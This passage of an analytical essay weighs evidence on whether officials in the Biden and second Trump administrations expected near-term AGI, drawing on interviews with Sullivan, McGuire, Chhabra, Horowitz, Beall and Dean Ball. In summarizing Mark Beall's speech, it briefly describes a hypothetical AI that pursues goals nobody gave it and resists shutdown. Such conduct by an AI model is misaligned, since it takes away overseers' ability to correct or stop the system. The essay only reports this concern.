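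The purpose of the exercise is uncertain for a similar reason. TIME's article was about a race to AGI, and Sullivan uses "AGI", "powerful AI" and "superintelligence" loosely. He may have told the reporter that the exercise was about AGI, or he may have used a vaguer phrase that the reporter made more specific. Since TIME attributes the description directly to him, the scenarios probably included something close to AGI. It is less certain that AGI was the main reason for the exercise.

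Buchanan had told Klein about foundations and trend lines but had not described any plan made for AGI. If TIME's description is right, the exercise partly fills that gap. He may not have mentioned it because it was classified.

Even so, an exercise of this kind is evidence of planning rather than belief, because its organizers supply the premise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar exercises that RAND has run openly. Participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of transformative AI to come, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Participants don't have to think the scenario is likely. TIME made a related point about Intelligence Rising, a game its reporter watched in Paris, whose rules are based on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years.

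Sullivan would not tell TIME how the White House exercises ended. It would help to know how many of the scenarios included AGI, when they assumed it would arrive, and whether departments had to do anything afterwards.

Nguyen asked Sullivan whether officials had ever run a scenario in which the private sector's interests won out over the government's. Sullivan replied, "I confess that we did not factor in the possibility" that the United States would roll back its own export controls. By then Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Sullivan said he had not expected the second Trump administration to reverse Biden's policy because the first had pursued a consistent one. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said. According to The Verge, he had told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he was not worried about Trump making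 deals with chief executives to loosen the restrictions.

This omission was important because Sullivan regarded the chip controls as one of America's main advantages over China, and the planners treated them as fixed. Any plan for AGI in the late 2020s would have to survive at least one presidential election and strong pressure from companies that wanted to sell chips. An exercise that assumed the controls would continue could help the Biden administration plan its next moves, but it was poor preparation for AGI under a later president. Sullivan's admission is awkward for him, which is a reason to believe it.

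### The 2024 memorandum and the talks with China

The administration's main written instructions on AI and national security were in a memorandum of October 2024. Sullivan (2024) introduced it at the National Defense University in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*. In the memorandum, Biden ordered the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments to adopt AI faster, within limits on how they could use it. He also made the AI Safety Institute AI companies' main government contact for safety testing and told intelligence agencies to treat foreign operations against American AI developers as a priority.

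Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution podcast that while he was in office, the United States led the world in developing advanced AI, but its security agencies were "behind the curve" in using it. He thought this was still true more than six months after he left. He said the Pentagon had brilliant people who understood the technology, but its culture and bureaucracy held them back. He worried that China's military was better positioned to adopt AI quickly and on a large scale.

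The White House had the same problem. Labenz had heard that staff still did AI research on their own computers at home, then tried to memorize the results and bring them to the office. Sullivan acknowledged the "disconnect". He said he used AI tools much less as national security adviser than he has since, even though he was "working on the issue every day". He blamed the government's slow adoption of new technology, as well as legal obstacles, especially on classified systems. Buchanan told ChinaTalk much the same thing, and neither man gains by admitting it, so this is among the better-supported facts about the period.

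The memorandum is evidence of action on AI, but not necessarily on AGI. An official who thought progress would stop in 2025 could still have signed an order to make better use of existing systems, and might have cared even more about adoption, since the government would have had years to benefit from a stable technology. Protecting the labs from foreign spies makes more sense if their next models will be far more powerful, but it is also an ordinary precaution for a valuable industry.

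Sullivan told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared a proposal for their presidents to direct talks on AI risk. The first session took place in Geneva in 2024. That November in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this the "lowest of low hanging fruit" in his interview with The Wire China, but it had taken about a year to negotiate. The agreement would matter if AGI arrived, but it also made sense for the AI of 2024, which was too unreliable to be involved in nuclear launches.

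Sullivan also told PBS that his staff regularly sent him memos about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that the government had followed it for "well more than a year" before its model surprised many people in January 2025. This suggests that his office paid closer attention to Chinese AI than outsiders realized. If the memos become public, they may show whether his staff were worried about AGI or only about a capable competitor.

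### Andreessen, Sullivan and the importance of China

Marc Andreessen's description of the Biden White House is much more alarming than Sullivan's. Klein played a version of it to Buchanan. According to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, Andreessen used the phrase "full government control" when he gave his account to the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024. He gave the account again to the journalist Bari Weiss the next month. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he had described the young staff at the May 2024 meetings as "radicalized". It also noted that nobody knew whom he had met or how they would remember the conversation.

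Andreessen said the meetings had helped persuade him to endorse Trump. He invests in startups, which would have suffered under the policy he described, and had given at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political committees, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's meetings. The dispute continued in March 2026, when David Sacks replied "True" to a video of Andreessen's account, MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Sacks had not worked for Biden, so his support adds no new testimony.

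Sullivan described a much calmer conversation to Axios. He said Andreessen accepted that a national security adviser must think about what could go wrong, but urged him to also consider the advantage of having the world's AI applications run on American technology instead of another country's. Sullivan thought this was "a very fair point".

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Axios gave no date for Sullivan's conversation, and there is no sign that he attended the meetings in May. Other officials may have said something drastic to Andreessen, while Sullivan listened politely on another occasion. Andreessen had suggested why his meetings might differ. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported him saying that the same person in Washington would talk about AI one way when it was the only topic and another way once China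 came up. The conversation Sullivan remembered was about competition with other countries, the subject on which the two men had the most in common.

If Andreessen's account is accurate, some officials wanted very tight control over AI, possibly because they expected it to become extraordinarily powerful. But they may instead have distrusted large technology companies or feared misinformation, so even a perfect record of the meetings might not settle whether they believed in near-term AGI. Sullivan's version is even weaker evidence of such a belief, because it shows that he thought about downside risks and was open to a commercial argument, which would have been part of his job whatever he thought about AGI.

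Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs, but "basically said" that nothing mattered except keeping China from winning. This is the journalists' summary of several unnamed people, and it doesn't fit easily with some of what Sullivan said on the record. He told TIME in February 2025 that safety was part of the reason to win the race, because AI had to "work for us rather than against us".

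The report is good evidence that competition with China was a leading motive for the administration's AI policy, but it does little to show that officials expected AGI soon. Governments also want to stay ahead in technologies that nobody expects to transform the world. When Sullivan defended the chip controls to Labenz, he pointed out that the United States had not given China the jet engine or hypersonic missiles either.

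## How far the belief spread among other Biden officials

Buchanan and Sullivan described a White House in which a few staff members were sure that AI would become very powerful, and their superiors were willing to listen. Neither said much about what the rest of the government expected. Several former colleagues have since given widely differing views. The staff who designed the chip controls talk about computing power and China. The president's science adviser preferred to discuss AI that people were already using, and a former deputy assistant secretary of defense thinks the idea of AGI is distorting US policy.

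### The chip-control team

Chris McGuire has given the most detailed account of why the administration restricted chip sales before ChatGPT came out. He was a career civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control and negotiated with Russia. In the Biden White House he worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and then for almost three years at the National Security Council, where he became deputy senior director for technology and national security. In 2026 he discussed the controls with Sebastian Mallaby on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

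McGuire said that in 2021 and 2022 the team "had a theory" that the scaling laws would hold. If they did, a technology that seemed only passable might soon be extremely good, and the chips used to train it would matter much more. McGuire expected AI to help armies with supplies and battlefield decisions, pilot autonomous weapons, and give whoever had the better system an advantage in cyberattacks and defense. He said a model that could think as well as humans "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task" would be extraordinarily valuable. Matching humans at every task comes close to a definition of AGI, but his argument holds even if AI matches them only at niche tasks.

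McGuire's colleagues believed the theory to different degrees. Some were completely convinced, while he thought he might have been among those who considered it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". He said they could still agree on the controls because the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what".

McGuire's explanation covers only the case in which AI chips matter a lot, so the decision to adopt the controls is some evidence of how confident the team was. If progress had stalled, the controls would still have reduced American companies' sales and given China a stronger reason to make its own chips, for a smaller benefit. The team must therefore have thought continued progress fairly likely, or valued the other military benefits enough to accept these drawbacks.

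McGuire explained the choice of chips in another podcast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*. He divided what a country needs for AI into hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications. He said China had more engineers, had at least as much data and adopted new technology quickly, while neither country had a large advantage in algorithms. Hardware was the only area where the United States had a big lead that it could protect.

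The team also needed a legal way to stop foreign factories from supplying China. The first Trump administration had found one in 2020, when it was trying to contain Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, depends on American technology, so the US government could forbid it to make chips for Huawei. McGuire told Mallaby that the Biden team extended this rule from Huawei to all of China, but only for certain types of chip. He called chipmaking equipment the foundation of the policy. Five companies make the vast majority of the advanced machines, of which three are American, one is Japanese and one is Dutch.

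The team's attention to chipmaking equipment suggests that it was looking more than two or three years ahead. A ban on chip sales affects Chinese AI companies almost at once, but a ban on the machines mainly limits the chips that China can make for itself years later. Anyone who expected AGI by 2025 would have had much less reason to restrict the machines. McGuire also expected the controls to hurt China more over time, as the most advanced models needed more chips. All of this is consistent with expecting AGI around 2030 or with having no date in mind.

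Mallaby knew of another argument for the controls that did depend on AGI. The head of a major AI lab had told him that it wouldn't matter if the controls eventually leaked, because they only had to slow China for three or four years, after which the race would be over. This argument relied on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that nobody can catch up with the leader.

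McGuire replied that the administration's thinking was never tied to an intelligence explosion. He said that if AI was going to be very powerful, "AGI or not, whatever", the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. He acknowledged that some people thought in terms of an explosion but did not say whether any of them had worked in the White House.

These two lines of reasoning lead to different policies. Someone who expects a short race can accept controls that fail after a few years, but officials who want a permanent lead have to keep updating them. McGuire said the Biden administration updated the equipment controls regularly, which fits his version somewhat better, but officials who expected a short race would also have wanted to close loopholes quickly.

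McGuire also said the team had considered managing AI jointly with China to keep it away from terrorists and rogue states. They rejected this because they thought the United States could keep a significant lead and doubted that China would cooperate in good faith. In his view, Chinese leaders saw arms control as something the United States had used to defeat the Soviet Union. The team had therefore thought about a world with very dangerous AI, which an ordinary trade restriction wouldn't require, but it treated China as the main problem.

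### What Chhabra believed then and forecasts now

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the NSC, spoke to ChinaTalk in September 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. He said "a big focus" in 2022 was the development of language models and where it was going. But the easiest point for people to understand, he said, was that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. He said this was true, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that perhaps at most 2 percent of the chips were used for such work.

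Buchanan had emphasized that everything in the official justification was true. Chhabra's account is compatible with this, but he concedes that officials relied on the nuclear argument partly because it was easy to explain, when the team was more interested in AI. This is the best evidence from the team that expectations about language models helped produce the controls, though it isn't evidence that officials expected AGI in particular.

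Chhabra also explained why the administration wanted "as large a lead as possible", the phrase from Sullivan's 2022 speech. Under the earlier "n minus 2" approach, the United States aimed to keep its rivals two generations behind. Chhabra said this approach became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the country had no comparable enemy. He believed China was now planning for war with the United States, so the old Cold War approach made sense again. He added that officials should accept more damage to trade if they think a technology could be transformative. On his account, rivalry with China was the reason for the controls, and expectations about AI affected how strict they should be.

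Chhabra also gave a forecast in the interview, apparently speaking for Anthropic: "We still think you'll see transformative capabilities over the next three years." He told listeners to discount this "in a healthy way", but thought that even a probability just above 50 percent, or of 60 or 70 percent, would have major consequences for strategy. Buchanan's forecast had a similar deadline and used a similarly loose term. But Chhabra made his forecast three years after the chip controls, while working for a frontier lab, so we can't infer from it what odds he would have given in 2022.

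Schneider asked Chhabra how much the small probability of radical, science-fiction futures had influenced policymaking. Chhabra answered by describing what AI could do in 2025. He said that Anthropic's engineers were using its coding model for about 90 percent of their tasks, and that a company demonstration suggested AI could repeat the breach of the credit bureau Equifax for less than 50 cents. These are good reasons to worry about cyberattacks, but Chhabra did not say how much the more radical possibilities had influenced policy.

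Chhabra suggested that belief in rapid progress was limited in 2022. He complained that it was always hard to get people to think even a year or two ahead about an exponential trend. He told Schneider that if he had predicted in 2022 what coding models would be doing three years later, many people would have been "quite skeptical". He also said that an official whose whole job is technology competition has to be in the room, because other officials will speak up for trade and good relations with China. The need for so much persuasion suggests that the rest of the government didn't already share the team's expectations.

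Most of the public evidence about Saif Khan's role comes from Buchanan, who counted him in the group that arrived in 2021. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Khan and Chhabra deserved "tremendous credit" for their work on the CHIPS Act, but working on a supply chain law doesn't show that Khan expected AGI.

Buchanan also said the administration could have taken a tougher approach and used American law to block almost all sales of chipmaking equipment to China, whichever country the machines came from. Instead it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments. It also waited a couple of years to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need. Buchanan says he was always a "maximalist" but recognizes that his superiors had other concerns. Those concerns are enough to explain the compromises, but the compromises would have been harder to justify to a president who expected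 AGI within a few years.

### The science office

Arati Prabhakar directed OSTP from 2022 to January 2025 and was Biden's chief adviser on science and technology, a cabinet-level post. She had earlier led DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In public, she talked about AI in terms quite different from near-term AGI, though she would have been one of the first people to consult about it if the administration had been working on the assumption that AGI was near.

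In June 2024 Prabhakar hosted an event on AI research for public purposes, where the speakers included the education secretary and the head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024). The next month, The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024) reported her view that the time to regulate AI was now. That October, she told the podcast host Tammy Haddad why she wasn't interested in how Sam Altman and others measured AI against human intelligence, according to the notes for *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Haddad, 2024).

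The October remark bears most directly on AGI, which is usually defined partly by comparison with human ability. Prabhakar was objecting to that comparison, which is different from predicting that machines won't match people soon. She may have thought AGI was far away, or that "as good as a human" is a poor guide to what the government should fund or regulate, regardless of when machines reach that level.

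Prabhakar kept to similar subjects after leaving office. The notes for her interview with The AI Download describe AI as "shaping our reality right now" and stress public engagement in AI policy. In Alchemist Accelerator's *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar* (2026), she discussed how publicly funded research had led to AI, GPS and mRNA vaccines. These interviews suggest that a senior official could work on AI policy throughout the period and describe the job without mentioning AGI, though they don't identify any colleagues who expected it.

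Alondra Nelson led OSTP for much of 2022, before Prabhakar took over. Her main contribution to AI policy was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on safety, discrimination and privacy in automated systems that affect matters such as hiring and credit. It dealt with harm from software that companies already used. OSTP published it in the same week of October 2022 that the Commerce Department issued the chip controls, with which another part of the White House was trying to control the supplies for models that did not yet exist.

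The Blueprint is weak evidence of what Nelson thought about AGI, because an official could expect AGI soon and still want to stop a hiring program from discriminating. Views within OSTP also differed. McGuire had started there, so at least one person in the office thought the scaling laws might well hold.

### The Pentagon: Horowitz's case against planning around AGI

Michael Horowitz was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, according to Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). He also directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He gave his views on AGI in an interview with ChinaTalk, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. *Trump's Pivot to Putin, AGI + The Future of Warfare* (Schneider, 2025) dates the interview to February 26, 2025, six days before Klein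 released his interview with Buchanan, so Horowitz was not responding to it.

Horowitz told Schneider that he had long been "extremely bullish" on AI for national defense. But he questioned the idea that AGI will arrive at a single moment and transform a country's power. He thought AI might keep improving, and people might still be arguing 15 years later over whether it counted as AGI. He also thought it was a mistake to treat a technical breakthrough as if the government had already adopted it. He feared that American companies would make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and the budget system held the government back, and that China might make them later but use them sooner.

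In September 2025, Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn made a longer case in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon because leading models still reasoned shallowly, lacked long-term memory and made things up. They also pointed out that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so a government that tries to reach it first doesn't know what would count as reaching it.

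Much of their argument doesn't rely on those weak points. Horowitz and Kahn compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which changed the world only as people found ways to use them. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't have power outlets until many years later. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, yet Ford came to dominate the car market because it was better at production. The first inventor or country didn't shut out everyone else in either case.

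Horowitz and Kahn concluded that the United States should treat its competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint". China was also investing in AGI, but it put more emphasis on getting industries to use existing AI. They wanted Washington to train public employees to use AI, modernize its data systems, spend billions of dollars on procurement and give university researchers more computing power. They noted that by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results. If the government showed how to fit AI into a large bureaucracy, private companies might follow.

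The essay objects to a government that neglects useful technology while "racing toward a myth", but it doesn't tell officials to stop thinking about AGI. It says research funding and more electricity would help with both near-term adoption and more advanced systems.

Horowitz and Kahn's forecast has held up less well than their advice on adoption. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November 2026, experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year because AI was speeding up research. An agency could still be slow to use such a system, as Horowitz and Kahn warned, but a sufficiently capable AI might make adoption much faster than it was for electricity.

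What Horowitz believed in office matters more for the history of the Biden administration than whether he was right. He was responsible for emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, and soon after leaving he doubted that there would be a single AGI moment. Nothing he has said suggests that he had changed his mind. If he already held this view in 2023, then not all the relevant senior officials assumed that AGI was near. He studied the subject despite his skepticism, and was a series editor of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published in the same month as his essay.

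Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that Biden officials issued executive orders regulating AI "in part based on concerns that AGI is on the horizon", which suggests that some of them took near-term AGI seriously. Horowitz worked in that administration, so he may have known this from colleagues. But the essay gives no details, and the claim helps its argument that Washington had become fixated on AGI. The AI Download credits Prabhakar with crafting the 2023 executive order, and her own descriptions of AI policy were about the present. The order had many contributors, and some could have been worried about AGI even if she was not. A memo or draft showing why officials chose particular provisions would be much better evidence than either account.

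### Beall's case for preparing

Mark Beall, who also worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a speech published in May 2025, he called AGI perhaps the defining challenge of the era and said there might be three years left to prepare. But his account is weak evidence of what the Biden administration believed, because the Pentagon memory he shared was from 2018, during Trump's first term, when he noticed a book about machine learning on the shelf behind Xi Jinping in a televised speech.

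Beall argued that the United States was in two races: a familiar competition with China for military and economic power, and a race by all of humanity to prepare for superintelligence before someone built it. He thought the country had to win the first without causing a disaster in the second. An AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, and it might pursue goals that nobody had given it and resist being shut down. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation, AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of places.

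He grouped his proposals under three verbs.

- **Protect:** The government should tighten export controls, stop Chinese researchers from renting restricted chips through cloud services, and decide when a model is too powerful to release openly. It should also make plans for attacks on data centers or AI researchers, and fund research on controlling AI at the level of the Manhattan Project.
- **Promote:** The Pentagon should adopt AI much faster, and the country should build more power plants and supply American AI to its allies.
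- **Prepare:** Officials should set up classified tests of dangerous capabilities, make the labs share far more information with the government, and look for early signs of foreign AGI programs. Beall also wanted a treaty with China and a plan for nationalizing AGI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

Beall based his confidence largely on what AI developers were saying. He argued that only a fool would entirely dismiss their warnings when they were buying remote bunkers. That is a fair reason to prepare for a possibility, but the developers could be sincere and still wrong. Beall was also relying on the same small set of companies as Buchanan and Sullivan had.

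Beall and Horowitz both want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and both think the country needs more electricity. They differ most over measures that make sense only if AGI is a real prospect, such as the treaty and the nationalization plan. Beall also thought the temptation to attack a rival close to AGI might grow. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that such an attack was very unlikely, because the attacker would have to be almost certain that AGI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew what to hit and when. A country with any doubt would probably rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power.

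Beall said in his speech that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or discounted the possibility. He blamed this partly on technologists who had avoided the capital for fear that talking about AGI would speed up the race. He was appealing for action, so he had a reason to make the government sound unprepared. He also said that people from both the Biden and Trump administrations had told him it was too late to stop the race. Some former Biden officials apparently expected something very large, then, but he didn't say who they were or whether they had thought so in office.

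### The intelligence agencies

Most of the public testimony about the intelligence agencies comes from Buchanan, who never worked in one. He credited Avril Haines and David Cohen with understanding AI, and called Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, one of the best civil servants he had worked with. But a leader who understood AI may have seen only that language models could help analysts read more documents or help hackers break into networks. Buchanan's praise is evidence that senior officials paid attention to AI, and perhaps that they had good judgment, but not that they believed AGI was near.

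Buchanan was less impressed with the institutions. He told ChinaTalk that many people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would say they had been doing AI for a long time and had paid for research on it in the 1980s. He thought this missed what had changed. He wanted to know how quickly an agency could start using a new commercial model on classified systems, and how far it would redesign its work around the model's abilities. The 2024 memorandum included a line about a paradigm shift "within AI" to make the point that the technology had changed. Officials who had to explain to the agencies that modern AI was different from the AI of the 1980s were far from having a common view about AGI.

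A later survey shows that the belief has become common in national security circles. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 people, including current and former officials, military officers and outside experts. Nearly half had served in the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

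The survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* can't show what Biden's officials believed. The project began in October 2025, nine months after they left, and many people had changed their minds about AI by the time the results came out. The sample also included academics and other outsiders. The institute's partner on the survey, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so experts who were already worried may have been more willing to take part. Even so, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". If specialists still thought this in 2026, most senior officials probably weren't expecting AGI two or three years earlier.

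The table separates what these officials said about AGI from what they said about AI in general.

| Witness | Office | Level of seriousness claimed | Level denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris McGuire | OSTP, then NSC | Action on chips, because AI might become very powerful; colleagues' belief in the scaling laws varied | Action because of AGI or an intelligence explosion |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC | Action on chips, with language models "a big focus"; his three-year forecast dates from 2025 | None, but he gave no odds for AGI as of 2022 |
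| Saif Khan | White House technology staff | Belief in the importance of computing power, according to Buchanan | None |
| Arati Prabhakar | OSTP | Attention and action on AI already in use; none specific to AGI | None outright, but she rejected human intelligence as the measure of AI |
| Alondra Nelson | OSTP | Action on existing automated systems, through the Blueprint; none specific to AGI | None |
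| Michael Horowitz | Defense Department | Action by other Biden officials, whose executive orders he says rested partly on concern about AGI | His own belief that AGI was imminent |
| Mark Beall | Defense Department, in 2018 | His own belief that AGI might be about three years away, as of 2025 | Attention to near-term AGI by many people in Washington |
| Intelligence leaders, according to Buchanan | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, CIA and National Security Agency | Attention to AI and an understanding of it | None |

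## Accounts from the second Trump White House

Buchanan told Klein that the next administration would have to deal with whatever was coming. Dean Ball joined that administration's OSTP in mid-April 2025 and stepped down on August 11, MeriTalk reported, after leading the drafting of the AI Action Plan. He has since talked about the job for many hours but said very little about what his colleagues thought about AGI. His few remarks on the subject are unusually careful.

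### What Ball said about his colleagues

Ball gave his fullest answer in an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. Nathan Labenz asked him how "AGI pilled" the different parts of the federal government were. Ball said a good number of people in the administration were convinced that AI would be extremely transformative, and a good number thought it was hype that would "peter out". He couldn't estimate the proportions because the people he ended up working with were "disproportionately likely" to belong to the first group. In the transcript, he starts to say they expect AGI, then changes this to AI.

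Ball named nobody on either side and gave no dates. He also thought some people had understood AGI intellectually but not emotionally. For him, understanding it emotionally included already missing things that AI would do away with. An official with only an intellectual understanding may agree in a meeting that AI will change everything, then carry on planning as before.

Labenz asked whether an AI specialist now had to be in the room for every issue. Ball said this was increasingly true, especially after Trump, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries appeared at the launch of the Action Plan. Officials took that as a signal to pay attention, and the few AI specialists had more meetings than they could handle.

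Labenz also asked whether planners made explicit assumptions about timing, for example, by making one plan in case Dario Amodei was right that mass unemployment would begin by 2027 and another in case he was wrong. Ball didn't mention any plan of this kind. He said the one date everyone was sure of was the end of Trump's term, January 20, 2029, which "happens to line up with lots of AI timelines". Officials working on electricity for data centers used a default deadline between 2028 and 2030.

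This coincidence makes the deadline poor evidence of what officials believed. Someone who expected AGI by 2029 would want the power plants by then, but so would someone who only wanted results before the president left office. Ball said he didn't know what timelines his colleagues would have used if the dates had not matched.

Labenz's last test was about the national debt. He asked whether anyone was arguing that growth from AI would pay for the large budget bill Congress had recently passed. Ball had thought of this himself but had never heard anyone else say it. That is evidence against a widespread belief in near-term AGI, because the argument would have been very useful to the bill's supporters, but the evidence is mild because a technology adviser would miss many conversations about the budget. Ball had heard AI come up in debates over immigration, where people asked why the country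 needed so many foreign workers if machines were about to do much of the work.

Labenz then asked about a "new deal" for workers, such as a four-day week to share the gains from AI. Ball said ideas like this had gained no support. He said the administration took workers' interests very seriously but didn't know how severe the disruption would be or whom it would affect. Buchanan had said something similar about the Biden White House, and neither man described a plan for mass job losses.

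Ball said AI was the president's "top technology priority", which ranks it above quantum computing or biotechnology, but not necessarily above trade or the border. When Labenz asked how much Trump himself thought about AI, Ball talked about the president's instinct to favor business and his support for the plan's principles, but didn't say whether Trump expected AGI.

Ball has spoken much more openly about his own forecasts, including in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Listeners can easily mistake these for the White House's views, so the table lists the two separately.

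| Subject | What Ball said about colleagues | What Ball believed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will be transformative | Divided, in proportions he couldn't estimate | Yes; he had been optimistic about deep learning since 2015 |
| Timing | No forecasts, but a default deadline of 2028 to 2030 for data center power | A hugely useful "cognitive Boeing 737" between 2027 and 2030 |
| AGI in the full sense | Some had grasped the idea, at least intellectually | Not especially close, as it would need to learn as flexibly as a person, from as few examples |
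| Superintelligence | No odds or dates | 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years, and perhaps within five to ten |
| AI and the national debt | Never heard anyone say AI would pay for it | Had considered the idea |

Ball thought the first very powerful AI systems would differ from human minds as a Boeing airplane differs from a bird. The airplane needs a runway, wastes energy and can't land on a branch, but it is extremely useful. Like Buchanan, Ball expected something extraordinary by about 2029 but hesitated to call it AGI.

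Ball's colleagues may not have been thinking about the same technology. He said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that many people in government had no settled way of thinking about AI. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast he recorded with two legal scholars on his last day in the job, he said that when some people on the political right hear "AI", they still think mostly of the algorithms that recommend social media posts. Asking these people whether they believed in near-term AGI would not have produced a very meaningful answer.

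While in office, Ball noticed that conservatives who worried about political bias in chatbots had begun to ask how anyone could know what values an AI system had, or whether it would do what people wanted. These are central questions in AI safety, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that a year earlier many on the right would have dismissed them as "lefty doomer stuff". This is evidence of growing attention to AI safety but not of belief in AGI, because a person can worry about a chatbot's politics without expecting it to become much more capable.

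Ball told Frazier and colleagues that he had a "front row seat" to private discussions of AI policy. He has generally described these discussions in outline, without saying who thought what. In an essay for Hyperdimensional, he said he would include no newsy anecdotes, and he kept everyone anonymous.

### What the labs told officials

Labenz asked Ball whether the frontier labs gave senior officials secret briefings. Ball said companies did share private information, and that some of it was important to his decisions. But he said there was no meeting where "they come in and say, here's our AGI road map", because the labs knew that government employees leak.

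Ball's new job made it harder in some ways to learn about the labs. He had friends among their researchers, but once he had a government email address, they became more nervous about talking to him and wanted their policy staff present. In one briefing, a well-known researcher had a script suited to officials who knew little about AI. Ball kept asking technical questions, and the policy staff grew uneasy when the researcher started to answer them. The Paperwork Reduction Act was also an obstacle, because it requires a lengthy approval process before an official can ask the same question of more than nine companies or members of the public.

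Ball thought he might have understood the labs better before he joined the government. The labs' warnings to Buchanan don't contradict this, since a company can tell officials to get ready without revealing its plans. Neither man describes secret evidence that AGI was near. If White House officials expected AGI soon, they probably relied on much the same evidence as well-informed outsiders had.

Officials also had little chance to learn from using AI at work. Staff were not allowed to use large language models on White House computers in 2025, and Biden's staff had also been unable to use new AI tools on theirs. Ball believed the obstacle was the Presidential Records Act, which governs what happens to White House documents. He used AI elsewhere to research laws and to simulate objections that agencies might raise, but never gave it the text of the plan.

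### What the Action Plan reveals

Ball designed the Action Plan as a to-do list for federal agencies. It has more than 90 recommendations, and he tried to choose measures agencies could take with their existing legal powers and money. He told Labenz that it was not meant to settle long-term questions about AI, which he thought the government couldn't yet answer.

Most of the plan would therefore make sense whether or not AGI was near. For example, it recommends that the intelligence agencies monitor what Chinese frontier labs can do. Officials would want this information urgently whether they expected AGI in 2028 or thought of AI as an ordinary strategic industry.

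The plan is weak evidence even of what its main drafter expected. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he would bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but would want considerably more confidence before recommending policies that affect many people, and that 60 or 70 percent might not be enough. By this standard, an official could think AGI more likely than not and still write a plan that does not depend on it.

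In June 2026 Ball gave another explanation. According to the notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he wrote the plan for the Washington of 2025 while hoping the same people would reread it once they were slightly more "AGI-pilled" and finally understand it. If so, he didn't think most of his readers took AGI seriously enough at the time.

But he said this almost a year later, when it was easier to present himself as having been ahead of his readers. In August 2025 he had also told Labenz that the plan had an unstated message, but he described that message as the idea that American institutions could adapt to AI and that people with different politics could work together on it. The two explanations are compatible, and Ball has said that when he defended open-source AI in public, he chose arguments that suited his audience over the ones that moved him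 most. Still, the earlier explanation is better evidence of what he had in mind while drafting.

Ball's remarks about how the White House works may be more useful than the plan itself. He told Statecraft that the chief of staff could look about ten days ahead, and that anything later was "impossibly far away". He found that staff had no time to develop new policies, so they had to arrive with their ideas already worked out. A few people could therefore be convinced that AGI would arrive before 2029 without anyone senior having time to plan for it.

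### The dispute over Ball's role

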